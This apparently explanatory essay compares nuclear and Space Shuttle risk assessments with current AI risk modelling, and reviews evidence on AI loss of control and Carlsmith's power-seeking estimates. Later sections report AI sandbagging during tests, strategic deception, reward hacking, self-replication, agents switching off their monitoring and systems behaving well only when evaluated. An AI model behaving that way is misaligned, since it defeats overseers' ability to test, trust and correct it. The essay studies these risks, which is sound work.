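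If every tsunami above 10 metres damaged the core, the trial results in TEPCO's 2006 study would imply a core damage frequency from tsunamis of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ a year. That is roughly 26 to 260 times the published total for Unit 1.

The plant would still have met the IAEA's target of 10⁻⁴ a year for existing reactors, so adding tsunamis to the PRA would have made them the main risk without necessarily making the plant look unacceptable. The IAEA argues, however, that even a basic tsunami PRA would have exceeded the target, partly because research published in 2001 had found that large tsunamis struck the Sendai plain, further north, every 800 to 1,100 years. This is plausible but less certain than the IAEA suggests, because in TEPCO's trial a repeat of the most recent of those tsunamis flooded the seawater pumps but did not reach the ground around the main buildings.

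The estimated probability of a tsunami depended heavily on the hazard model. Japanese government researchers later recalculated the yearly probability of a tsunami at Fukushima reaching its 2011 height. It was less than one in a million with the older model of earthquake sources and about one in 1,000 with a newer one. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority also reports that an assessment dated just before the earthquake gave a higher result with the newer kind of model. The researchers had hindsight, but their comparison shows that a PRA can include the right hazard and still underestimate its probability a thousandfold.

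Nobody outside TEPCO had to approve any of this. The regulator at the time, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), knew about the re-evaluations based on the civil engineers' method but did not request or review them. The IAEA's *The Great East Japan Earthquake Expert Mission* (2011) found that NISA had not reviewed or approved the resulting protective measures either. In 2006 NISA ordered owners to recheck their plants against new earthquake guidelines, which also mentioned tsunamis. The reports it had received for Fukushima Daiichi by the end of 2010 did not cover tsunamis, which TEPCO had until 2016 to evaluate.

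### Unknown, out of scope or not acted on

The size of the earthquake surprised Japanese seismologists, who had not thought magnitude 9 was credible in this trench. The IAEA says they could have considered it credible, because earthquakes of magnitude 9.5 in Chile and 9.2 in Alaska had struck the same Pacific belt in the 1960s. International practice was to use evidence from similar regions when the local record was too short.

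Foreseeing the flood did not require foreseeing a magnitude 9 earthquake. TEPCO calculated a tsunami height of 15.7 metres by modelling a much smaller earthquake off Fukushima. The close match with the 2011 tsunami was partly luck, because the real waves came from several parts of a much larger rupture and reinforced each other as they reached the plant. Oreskes and colleagues warned that models can match reality for the wrong reasons. TEPCO's calculation was still good enough to show that the site might flood.

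The narrow scope of the PRA best explains the low published figures. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission had recommended PRAs of internal events in the 1990s but did not require them for floods or earthquakes, because it already considered the risk from Japanese reactors to be low. The plant had a warning in 1991, when seawater from a corroded pipe flooded a generator room at Unit 1. The IAEA estimates from this incident that flooding would disable the emergency power equipment at least once in 1,000 reactor-years. The estimate is rough because the leak did not damage the core, but it is based on the plant's own history and does not depend on a theory of earthquakes.

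Scope does not explain why TEPCO left the plant unprotected after 2008. TEPCO said that there was no historical record of such an earthquake off Fukushima, that the civil engineers' method was the accepted standard and other utilities used it, and that government bodies had not adopted the Headquarters' view. These were fair reasons to doubt the calculation, but they did not justify doing nothing while experts reviewed it, because TEPCO could have taken partial precautions, such as protecting the generators and batteries from water.

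Tokai Daini, a plant further down the coast, shows the value of acting on an uncertain estimate. Its owner recalculated the tsunami height after the local government published a new disaster scenario, and built a higher wall around the seawater pumps. Ebisawa, Sugino and colleagues report in *Usability of Tsunami PRA Based on Accidents of Fukushima Dai-ichi NPP* that workers had not finished sealing the holes in one part of the wall when the tsunami came. Water got in and disabled one of the three pumps that cooled the emergency generators, but two of the generators kept running. Acton and Hibbs conclude that without the work on the wall, the plant would almost certainly have lost all three. A similar wall would not have saved Fukushima Daiichi, where the tsunami was much higher, but watertight rooms for the power equipment might have.

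### What changed in Japan and the United States

Before the accident, Japan's regulator had no authority to make owners of existing plants meet new requirements. A "back-fit" rule gave it that authority, and *Tsunami hazard* (2013) reports that Japan prepared new design criteria for July 2013 to accompany the rule. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan issued the country's first standard for tsunami PRAs in December 2011. Since December 2013, owners have also had to carry out PRAs every five years and publish them. The PRAs for restarted pressurised water reactors include earthquakes and tsunamis.

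TEPCO's current results come from Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a plant on Japan's west coast where one reactor restarted in 2026. *Tsunami PRA and Its Protective Measures at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Power Plant* (Souma, Imai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the core damage frequency from tsunamis at Unit 7 is 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ a year without the seawalls, watertight doors and other measures added after Fukushima. With those measures, the original model gave a frequency of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ a year. A more detailed model from 2024 gave 2.3 × 10⁻⁷, mainly because floodwater entered the reactor building at lower tsunami heights in that model.

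The low figure therefore depends almost entirely on the new defences. Suppose they failed together 1% of the time for some reason that the model leaves out. That alone would add about

(2.1 × 10⁻⁴) × 0.01 = 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ a year

which is nine times the newer result. Souma and colleagues rank the events that contribute most to the risk, and watertight doors that someone leaves open are near the top. But they keep the size of each contribution confidential, so an outsider can't tell whether open doors account for 2% of the risk or half of it.

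Other Japanese results raise similar questions. *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants "So Safe"?* (Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 Japanese pressurised water reactors with 26 American ones of the same generation, looking only at internal events and excluding flooding where possible. The mean core damage frequency was 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ a year for the Japanese reactors and 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ for the American ones.

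Narukawa and colleagues doubt that the Japanese plants are ten times safer. A separate emergency facility, one major addition since the accident, lowers the frequency by a factor of only about two. Japanese analysts also use lower failure rates for some important components, such as emergency generators, but public information is too limited to show how much each factor contributes. Many of the new figures are higher than the 2004 figures for the same plants, while American estimates have tended to fall since the 1990s. This suggests that the earlier Japanese PRAs were too optimistic. Narukawa and colleagues warn that a low figure with no transparent basis can be used to argue for leaving a plant as it is.

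American practice changed too. In *PSA Technology Reminders and Challenges Revealed by the Great East Japan Earthquake*, written for the NRC, Siu, Compton and colleagues (2016) say that PRA analysts had generally discounted external floods before Fukushima. The NRC then had owners inspect their plants' flood protection. The inspections found problems with barriers and procedures, and showed that a flood well below the design level could pose a significant risk if water got through a failed seal or an unnoticed opening. Analysts would miss this risk if they asked only whether the water would rise above the wall. At the Onagawa plant, on the same coast as Fukushima, the 2011 tsunami stayed below site level but came in through a tide gauge opening, and two of one reactor's three emergency generators stopped.

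### The Space Shuttle

NASA's Space Shuttle is a useful second case because it flew often enough to test some of the estimates. In 135 flights, NASA lost two of the spacecraft with their crews. The first was Challenger, which broke apart on the 25th flight, in January 1986.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from management. One safety officer had started with the record of earlier rockets, which had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. He thought that better technology and special care might reduce the rate to about 1 in 100.

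If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of losing a shuttle in the first 25 flights would have been 1 in 4,000, and the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights about one in a million. At the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 per flight, those chances are 22% and 39%. The flight record is enough to reject the managers' figure but not the engineers'.

Near the end of the Shuttle programme, NASA's safety analysts used their latest PRA to estimate the risk of earlier flights. They removed later safety improvements from the model and included dangers that NASA had come to understand only through experience. They estimated a risk of roughly 1 in 10 per flight in the early years, falling to about 1 in 90 by the end. On this estimate, even an engineer who had said 1 in 100 before Challenger was too optimistic by a factor of ten.

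The recalculated figure also comes from a model. If the risk was 1 in 10 per flight, the chance of completing the first 24 flights safely was 0.9²⁴, or about 8%, so their success took some luck. But those 24 flights could not have ruled out a risk of 1 in 10, because the 95% upper bound on the risk after 24 successes is about 12% per flight.

NASA knew about both hazards before the accidents. Hot gas had damaged the seals in the booster rockets on flights before the Challenger accident, and foam from the fuel tank had struck shuttles many times before a piece of it fatally damaged Columbia in 2003. NASA had accepted both problems largely because the shuttles kept coming back. Feynman objected in particular to NASA's claim that the seals had a safety factor of three because the gas had eroded one only a third of the way through. The design did not allow for any erosion.

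### Which checks could have found the omissions?

Checking the Fukushima PRAs against a quality standard was the most likely way to find that they left out tsunamis. The IAEA's standards required owners to consider external hazards, and American societies had already published a PRA standard for such hazards in 2003. A reviewer using either could have noticed the omission without knowing anything about the Japan Trench.

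An engineering standard contributed to the underestimate of the tsunami's height. Everyone who followed the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' method left out the same earthquake, and TEPCO waited partly because the method was widely accepted. The society (2016) has acknowledged that owners used its method at Fukushima Daiichi and that it failed to predict the scale of the tsunami.

The IAEA is confident that independent international reviewers would have recommended better methods, but nobody had invited it or the World Association of Nuclear Operators to review Fukushima Daiichi. The claim is reasonable, though the IAEA runs such reviews and has an interest in their reputation. Some evidence also counts against it, since the Japan Society of Civil Engineers notes that both the IAEA and the NRC had cited the society's method in their own reports. An IAEA team that visited NISA in 2007 did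 notice that Japan had no regulations for accidents beyond the design basis and suggested a more systematic approach, but no effective action followed before 2011.

Comparing risk estimates would have signalled a problem without identifying its cause. The IAEA points out that Fukushima Daiichi's core damage frequencies were at least a hundred times lower than those of similar reactors elsewhere, and that nobody investigated why. TEPCO had done something similar to a model comparison when it calculated tsunami heights of 6.1, 9.2 and 15.7 metres from different earthquake sources. It had found the model uncertainty, but treated it as a reason for more study. At NASA, engineers' and managers' estimates of the risk of losing a Shuttle differed by a factor of 1,000, so at least one estimate had to be wrong by a factor of about 32 or more.

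Seed questions would have worked better at NASA than at Fukushima. NASA managers who believed in a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would probably have done badly on questions about how often rockets fail, and the correct answers were available. Seismologists could have done very well on questions about ordinary Japanese earthquakes and still have ruled out a magnitude 9 earthquake, because no question based on the Japanese record could have tested that belief.

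### Missing analysis or a failed method?

PRA specialists reply that these cases count against how people used the method, not against the method itself. Siu and colleagues divide the lessons of Fukushima into "reminders", where analysts probably had adequate techniques but needed to use them, and "challenges", where routine techniques were missing. Dropping external hazards from an analysis too early is a reminder. Epstein (2011), in *A Probabilistic Risk Assessment Practioner looks at the Great East Japan Earthquake*, likewise attributes the accident to failures of equipment, planning and institutions.

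The best evidence for this reply comes from NISA's own technical support organisation, which had been developing tsunami PRAs since 2004. Ebisawa and colleagues, who worked there, describe one of its event trees, in which a tsunami disables the outside power supply, the seawater pumps and the generators. Steam-driven pumps cool the core for a while, but the core is damaged if nobody restores the other systems in time. This is close to what happened in 2011. Ebisawa and colleagues were judging their own organisation's work, but it had published the scenarios in 2008, before the accident.

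The reply is less convincing for what happened after the wave hit. Siu and colleagues list accidents at several reactors at once, long emergencies and the effects of fear on operators among the challenges for PRA. At Fukushima, workers connected a mobile power supply to Unit 2 on the afternoon of 12 March, and minutes later an explosion at Unit 1 damaged it. Analysts had no routine way of modelling that kind of interaction between reactors. TEPCO had also cited the lack of an established method as a reason for not doing a tsunami PRA.

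Defenders of any model could blame every missed accident on "missing analysis", so this reply is convincing only if analysts could have included the accident with the knowledge and techniques of the time. They could have included the flooding at Fukushima, since the event tree, a trial frequency and a calculated height all existed by 2008. The omission therefore does not discredit the method, but the published estimate of 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ a year was still wrong, and it misled anyone who relied on it.

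## How AI risk models have been checked so far

Since 2025, several groups have adapted the nuclear industry's way of calculating risk to AI. They have even less data than the analysts at Fukushima Daiichi, who at least had records of past tsunamis. How well anyone can check their estimates depends partly on how the groups produce them.

### Three ways to estimate AI risk

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, describes the method closest to a nuclear PRA. It gives assessors a spreadsheet and a long list of an AI system's features, covering what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could affect. The assessor takes one feature at a time, imagines it at the highest level the system could plausibly reach, and considers what harm would then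 become possible. For each harm, the assessor writes out the steps leading to it and chooses a severity band and a likelihood band.

There are six severity bands, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and nine likelihood bands, from better than 1 in 10 to less than one in a trillion. A table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. The bands are meant to avoid false precision about events that have never happened, but errors can still build up along a chain of steps. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a dangerous ability exists, a 10% chance that someone then misuses it, and a 5% chance that the misuse causes serious harm:

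0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001

If each of these could be too low by a factor of three, the answer could be too low by a factor of 27, which is more than the tenfold width of the top likelihood band.

The spreadsheet's summary also combines scenarios differently from a nuclear PRA. For each group of features, it reports the highest risk level of any scenario, so that milder scenarios don't dilute the worst one. A PRA adds up the frequencies of all its accident sequences. Ten independent scenarios that each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe have an almost 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of causing at least one, but the summary would show only the level for 1%. A careful reader could notice this from the spreadsheet's counts of scenarios in each combination of bands.

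SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, produces numbers instead of bands. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose a scenario, such as a criminal group attacking small businesses with ransomware.
2. Break it into quantities that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate each quantity without AI.
4. Choose benchmarks that measure relevant abilities of AI models.
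5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if criminals had an AI model that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a certain difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by simulation, drawing random values from the experts' ranges many times over.

For cyberattacks, the quantities are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. As an illustration, suppose 200 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. The expected damage is

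200 × 10 × 0.05 × $100,000 = $10 million a year

If AI raises the number of groups to 300, the attempts to 15 and the success rate to 8%, the damage rises to $36 million. The total more than triples, although no single quantity grows by more than 60%. Assessing only one of these effects would miss most of the increase. However, a single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

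AI companies have published thresholds at which they would add safeguards. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, found that most of these thresholds are yes-or-no tests of ability that rely on undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant". They propose thresholds based on probabilities, which they would calculate with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which an arrow from one to another means that the first affects the probability of the second.

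A two-variable network shows the idea (the numbers are again illustrative). Analysts think there is a 20% chance that a new AI model can write phishing emails as well as an expert. If it can, 10% of phishing campaigns will succeed, and otherwise 4% will. The overall success rate is

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 4% = 5.2%

The AI model then passes a writing test that 90% of expert-level models pass, but only 30% of weaker ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is expert-level rises to

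(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43%

and the expected success rate rises to about 6.6%. If a regulator had set the threshold at 6%, this test result would have crossed it.

Real networks need many more numbers. A variable with three yes-or-no causes needs 2³ = 8 probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024, most of which would have to come from experts. Standard Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, so they are awkward for modeling attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

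### From misuse to loss of control

Most of the detailed work has been on misuse, where a person uses AI to do harm.

| Method | Result | Main application | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Risk level from 0 to 9 | General spreadsheet, in early user testing | Among the hazards to assess |
| Murray and colleagues | Range for yearly harm | Cyberattacks | Expected to suit the method, but not yet tested in depth |
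| Jackson and colleagues | Probability of crossing a threshold | Phishing | Outside the case study |

Murray and colleagues argue that their method should carry over to loss of control because it also involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. The structural comparison is reasonable, but much of the evidence they use for cyberattacks has no equivalent for loss of control. Their third step estimates the risk without AI, and they acknowledge that loss of control has no such baseline. For cyberattacks, they can also draw on incident reports and on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the workshop report by Jackson and colleagues, nobody has made a similar catalogue for loss of control.

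The AI system might also distort the evidence about itself. The fourth and fifth steps rely on tests of what AI models can do, and a model might hide its abilities during testing, which researchers call sandbagging. A pump cannot do this. Murray and colleagues warn that if a risk model included the chance that tests understate an AI model's abilities, this one number would outweigh all the others. Suppose the yearly risk of loss of control is one in a million if the tests are accurate and one in a hundred if they are not, and there is a 10% chance that they are not. The total is

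0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

which is a thousand times the figure that assumes accurate tests. Refining the other inputs would make almost no difference to it.

The SaferAI method also leaves out routes to harm that nobody has modelled. When several known routes lead to the same harm, it calculates the chance that at least one succeeds. Bayesian networks often include a "leak" term for the unmodelled routes, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, while acknowledging that they have not included every route. If two known routes each have a 1% chance of success, the method gives about 2%, whereas with a leak of 5% it would give nearly 7%. Zero is almost certainly wrong, but nobody knows what the leak should be for loss of control, and the Indian Point analysts' low figure for "other" accidents shows how easily people underestimate it.

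### "State of the art" without a definition

The European Union's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but the workshop report found no consensus on what that is. Specialists still disagree on basic choices, such as whether event trees, fault trees or Bayesian networks best suit a given AI risk. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, also calls for developers to assess catastrophic risks but largely leaves the method to them. A developer could therefore follow almost any reasonable procedure and call it state of the art, and an inspector would have no agreed standard for checking that claim.

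AI lacks most of the conditions that let nuclear engineers write a detailed standard, since AI systems change every few months and there is little failure data. But a standard could require good records without prescribing a method. Workshop participants suggested that modellers keep a register of the assumptions behind each number, the evidence for it and their confidence in it. They generally favoured updating a risk model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI model, rather than only on fixed dates.

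They also suggested measures of a risk model's internal quality. One uses Shapley values, which divide a result among the inputs according to how much each contributes. If the same inputs contribute most whichever experts supply the numbers, the model's structure is at least coherent. Jackson and colleagues note that this doesn't show the model is accurate. For example, a network that sets the leak term to zero, and so assumes there are no routes beyond those it includes, could still rank the included routes with perfect stability.

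In a SaferAI study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A policy scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the practice and 100% if it met the highest standard. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A policy that combined the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%.

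Meta scored 41% for risk modelling, xAI scored 31%, and the other ten companies scored between 4% and 29%. No company published the probability or severity of the scenarios it had modelled, so outsiders have no numbers to check. None scored above 10% for improving its risk models with the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Scores for independent oversight were also low. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero.

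Some companies left risks out altogether. Cohere's policy excluded AI systems that act autonomously or copy themselves, because it considered studies of these risks "limited in their methodological maturity". TEPCO gave a similar reason for not doing a tsunami PRA. Immature methods are a good reason to distrust an estimate, but they are not evidence of how large the risk is.

These ratings are better evidence of what companies have promised than of what they do. Stelling and colleagues scored only the published policies, so a company with good private practices and a short policy would do badly. They also checked whether a policy included a practice, not how good the practice was. SaferAI has some stake in the results, since it helped write the policy of G42, which came third, and promotes its own approach to risk modelling. The ratings are also going out of date. Anthropic, for example,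 replaced its rated policy in February 2026.

### Three planted errors

SaferAI has also tested a reviewer by planting errors in a risk model. Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert a scenario in which criminals attack a small or medium-sized business with ransomware. The expert had to review twelve probabilities. For three of them, the researchers had replaced the original estimate with a false one and rewritten the explanation to match.

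| Step in the attack | Original | False | The expert's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run malicious code on the victim's computers | 50% | 85% | "Probably a little high", perhaps 60% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 90% | "A little high, too" |
| Collect data to use for extortion | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be much of an obstacle |

The expert objected to all three, each time favoring a move back toward the original. Murray and colleagues conclude that their review process works as planned, at least for cyberattacks. The test was a good idea, because the reviews of nuclear PRAs described earlier gave no detection rate for planted errors, but it supports only a much weaker conclusion than theirs.

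Three errors are too few to show that a reviewer is reliable. A reviewer who catches each error with probability p has a p³ chance of catching all three, which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 0.37. So a reviewer who misses more than 60% of errors would still get a perfect score one time in twenty. To show with 95% confidence that a reviewer catches at least 90% of errors, the researchers would need to plant 29 errors, and the reviewer would have to catch them all.

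The result also depends on how often the expert objected to estimates that nobody had changed. The published record covers only the three false ones. If the expert questioned just three of the twelve, the chance of picking the right three by luck was 1 in 220. If the expert questioned nine of the twelve, it was

(9 × 8 × 7) / (12 × 11 × 10) ≈ 38%

Two of the three comments were that an estimate was a little high, and a generally sceptical reviewer might have written the same about many of the other estimates.

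The researchers had also warned the expert that the scenario might contain false values. Reviewers don't normally get such a warning, and people look harder for errors when they know there may be some. A fairer test would give the same material to several reviewers and warn only some of them.

The planted errors were small by the standards of risk analysis. If an attack succeeds only when every step does, the three changes multiply its chance of success by

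(0.85/0.5) × (0.9/0.7) × (0.25/0.9) ≈ 0.61

The first two errors raise the result and the third lowers it, so together they would have reduced it by only 39%. By comparison, the teams that analysed the ammonia store disagreed by factors of thousands. But small errors should be harder to notice than large ones, so the expert deserves some credit for questioning them.

All three errors were wrong numbers in steps that the expert could see. The researchers did not remove a step or leave out a whole route of attack, the kind of omission that did the most damage at Fukushima. The expert could also compare the estimates with years of real ransomware cases. Someone reviewing a scenario in which an AI system escapes human control would have no such cases, so this result doesn't automatically apply there.

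### Outside reviewers and AI reviewers

How much an outsider can find also depends on what the developer lets them see. A detailed risk model of a cyberattack could help attackers, so workshop participants proposed publishing the broad findings and giving the detailed scenarios and numbers only to trusted technical bodies. This seems sensible, but most independent experts could then not trace a number back to its source. The Lewis group found its best-documented errors in the Reactor Safety Study by tracing numbers in this way.

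Participants also wanted developers to build the basic risk models and outsiders to challenge them, with no organisation both advising and auditing the same company. Jackson and colleagues suggest that assigning evaluators at random could reduce conflicts of interest. This would be stricter than American nuclear practice, where the plant's owner helps choose the reviewers. They also propose legal protection for companies that disclose a risk in good faith before they have a way to reduce it.

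AI systems could in principle help with the shortage of qualified reviewers, for example by checking arithmetic or tracing a number to its source. Researchers could test how well AI systems do this by planting errors for them to find. But Jackson and colleagues warn that using AI systems to supply the estimates in a risk model is circular, because they share the basic design of the systems being assessed. An AI reviewer would raise the same concern.

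### The case for several risk models

The workshop report argues that the field should expect many risk models instead of one, partly because different decisions need different models. A regulator who wants to know whether an AI system has crossed a threshold may need a cautious upper estimate, whereas a company choosing between two safeguards only needs to know which reduces the risk more. The other reason is that comparing models with different assumptions can show which assumptions matter.

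Jackson and colleagues say that confidence should increase when such models agree, but this is true only if the models' errors are at least partly independent. Workshop participants also wanted modelling teams to share standard components, such as a common list of the steps in an attack, to save work and make results easier to compare. This would make independent errors less likely, because a step missing from the list would be missing from every model that used it. Teams could also share errors if they all measured AI abilities with the same benchmarks. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two methods can't rule out that both are wrong.

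The report also suggests combining models by Bayesian model averaging, as weather forecasters do. This gives more weight to models that have predicted well. Forecasters can calculate the weights because they find out every day whether it rained, but for catastrophes the weights would hardly move. Suppose one risk model puts the yearly chance of loss of control at 1 in 10,000, another puts it at 1 in 100, and both start with a weight of 50%. After a year without loss of control, the weight of the first is

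0.9999 / (0.9999 + 0.99) ≈ 50.2%

After ten such years it is still only about 52.5%, so the average would stay close to half the higher estimate and depend almost entirely on the weights chosen at the start.

A comparison exercise would show more about why the models differ. As with the ammonia store, several teams could model the same loss-of-control scenario separately, then again with some assumptions fixed. They would first have to agree on what counts as loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines it as occurring when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system. The paper concentrates on systems that actively resist control, and excludes cases where people gradually hand over decisions until they can't take them back. Other researchers include those cases, or distinguish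 brief, minor deviations from a permanent loss of control.

These differences could easily produce estimates several orders of magnitude apart. A team that counts every minor deviation as loss of control might conclude that it is nearly certain this year, while a team that counts only permanent loss might put the chance at 1 in 10,000, even if both agree completely about what AI systems will do. The disagreement about pipe lengths at the ammonia store was of the same kind, but smaller.

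### Testing one step at a time

Researchers can test individual steps of a risk model before any catastrophe occurs. Murray and colleagues plan to publish predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps people carry out cyberattacks. Ordinary crime statistics might also test some of their predictions. One of their risk models predicts a large increase in a form of ransomware attack once AI models can solve nearly all the tasks in BountyBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. If security companies then saw no increase, that would count against the risk model.

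The reverse is less clear, because an increase in attacks could have other causes. AI models keep improving and criminals keep changing their methods, so it is hard to attribute a rise to a particular level of AI ability. As more attackers use AI, there are also fewer attacks without it to use as a baseline. Past incidents are an inconsistent guide too, because sources disagree about the damage and often don't record whether AI played a part.

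The testable parts of loss of control are mostly tendencies and abilities of AI systems. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. Three of the researchers rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure (construct validity), whether it covered the whole property (content validity), and whether the results would hold in real use (external validity). They settled disagreements by majority vote.

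| Property | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Seven assessments, with several independent demonstrations |
| Reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task) | Weakly plausible | Two studies that agree |
| Autonomous replication (making working copies of itself) | Speculative | Two studies that conflict |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and what situation it is in) | Weakly implausible | The strongest study is negative and two others are positive |
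| Agency, persuasion, self-preservation, and pursuing the wrong goal in new situations | Weakly plausible | Few studies or narrow experiments |

None of the 19 studies had high external validity. Most of the positive results came from artificial settings, so it is unclear how often the same behaviour would occur in ordinary use. An AI system that deceives people in an experiment may be pursuing a goal or repeating a pattern prompted by its instructions. The Halden simulator study was also artificial, but less so, because its crews were real operators dealing with realistic accidents.

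"Weakly plausible" describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability, so a risk model can't use it as one. The verdicts also depend on how strict the raters are. Stricter scoring would change situational awareness to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could change it to "weakly plausible". Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, so the sample probably favours striking results, which makes the cautious verdicts more convincing as a judgement of the studies. But the studies cover AI systems released up to mid-2025, which are much less capable than those of late 2026, so the verdicts are weak evidence about current systems.

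Better experiments could fix only some of this. The most realistic test of whether an AI system can copy itself across the internet and evade shutdown would be to let it try, which no responsible researcher would do. Uuk and colleagues conclude that high external validity may be unachievable for the most dangerous properties. The lack of strong evidence for these properties therefore partly reflects the limits on safe research, and it would be a mistake to treat it as evidence of safety.

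### What a successful prediction would show

Researchers can learn more from contained tests by predicting the results first. Suppose two risk models include the chance that an AI agent, working in a sealed copy of a company's network, will try to switch off its monitoring. The estimate is 1% per task in the first model and 10% in the second. If the agent then tries in 9 of 100 independent runs, the probability of exactly this result is about 13% under the second model and less than one in a million under the first. An afternoon of testing could therefore distinguish the models much better than ten years without a catastrophe.

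This would be progress, because it would show that one team understood the agent's behaviour better than the other. If both teams had published their predictions in advance, the losing team could not explain the result away. A failed prediction would be especially useful, as the Halden study showed.

But the test covers only one step. An attempt leads to loss of control only if nobody notices it in time, the agent gets beyond the network, and people can't stop it afterwards. If the winning team puts the chance of that last step at 1 in 1,000 and the true chance is 1 in 10, its estimate of the total risk will be a hundred times too low, however well it predicted the attempts.

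Contained tests also can't rule out rare failures that are still frequent enough to matter. If an agent never escapes in 1,000 runs, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.3% per run. An AI system that does a million similar tasks a day could escape 3,000 times and stay within that bound. The bound also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in real use as in the test. Workshop participants worried that AI systems may recognise when they are being evaluated, and a system that behaves well only during evaluations would pass any number of runs.

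A test that runs one copy of an AI model at a time could measure the failure rate accurately and still miss the case in which all the copies fail together. A company may run thousands of copies of the same model. Because they share everything they learned in training, a situation that makes one copy misbehave could affect many others at the same moment. These would be common-cause failures, like those of generators that share bad fuel.

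## Can experts on AI loss of control be calibrated?

Contained tests can supply numbers for a few steps on the way to loss of control, but the other numbers have to come from people's judgement. The classical model could show whose judgement deserves more weight, but only if organisers can find suitable seed questions and if skill on those questions carries over to judgements about loss of control.

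### The same steps, very different numbers

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided one route to disaster into six steps. Joseph Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risk. His route begins with AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion, and that can also make plans and understand what gaining power would achieve. It ends in an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The probability of each step assumes that the earlier ones have happened, so multiplying all six gives the risk by 2070:

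0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised this to more than 10%.

Open Philanthropy invited outsiders to review the argument, and twelve of them gave their own estimates. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked about the same steps in a survey of 21 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, mostly geopolitical ones. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) reports the superforecasters' median estimates.

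| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Reviewers | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such AI systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 10% to over 99% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20% to 90% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 58% |
| Some seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10% to 95% | 25% |
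| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | Under 1% to 95% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% to 98% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 0.00002% to over 77% | 1% |

The ranges for single steps leave out a few answers from reviewers who reworded a step or may have misread it.

The highest total is nearly four million times the lowest. Two reviewers who answered every step, the philosopher David Thorstad and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, show where such a gap can come from. Thorstad's probabilities multiply to about 0.00002% and Kokotajlo's to 44%. They almost agree on whether the technology will arrive (75% and 77%), and both give 98% to the last step. But they differ by a factor of 750 on whether safe systems are much harder to build, and by 190 on whether the damage would grow into a permanent loss of power. Without those two steps, their totals would differ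 by a factor of only about 14.

The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that people would have reasons to build dangerous systems. Their medians for the first three steps multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. But for the last three steps, their medians multiply to 0.5% and his numbers to 25%. Part of that gap reflects values, which no forecasting record can settle, because the last step is about how bad it would be for humans to lose power to AI systems.

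Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little in response. He did not find the superforecasters' written arguments persuasive, and he was unsure how far to defer to them on questions decades away, where their record is less proven. These are fair reasons, but someone whose estimate was too high could give the same ones. He also acknowledged that most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it.

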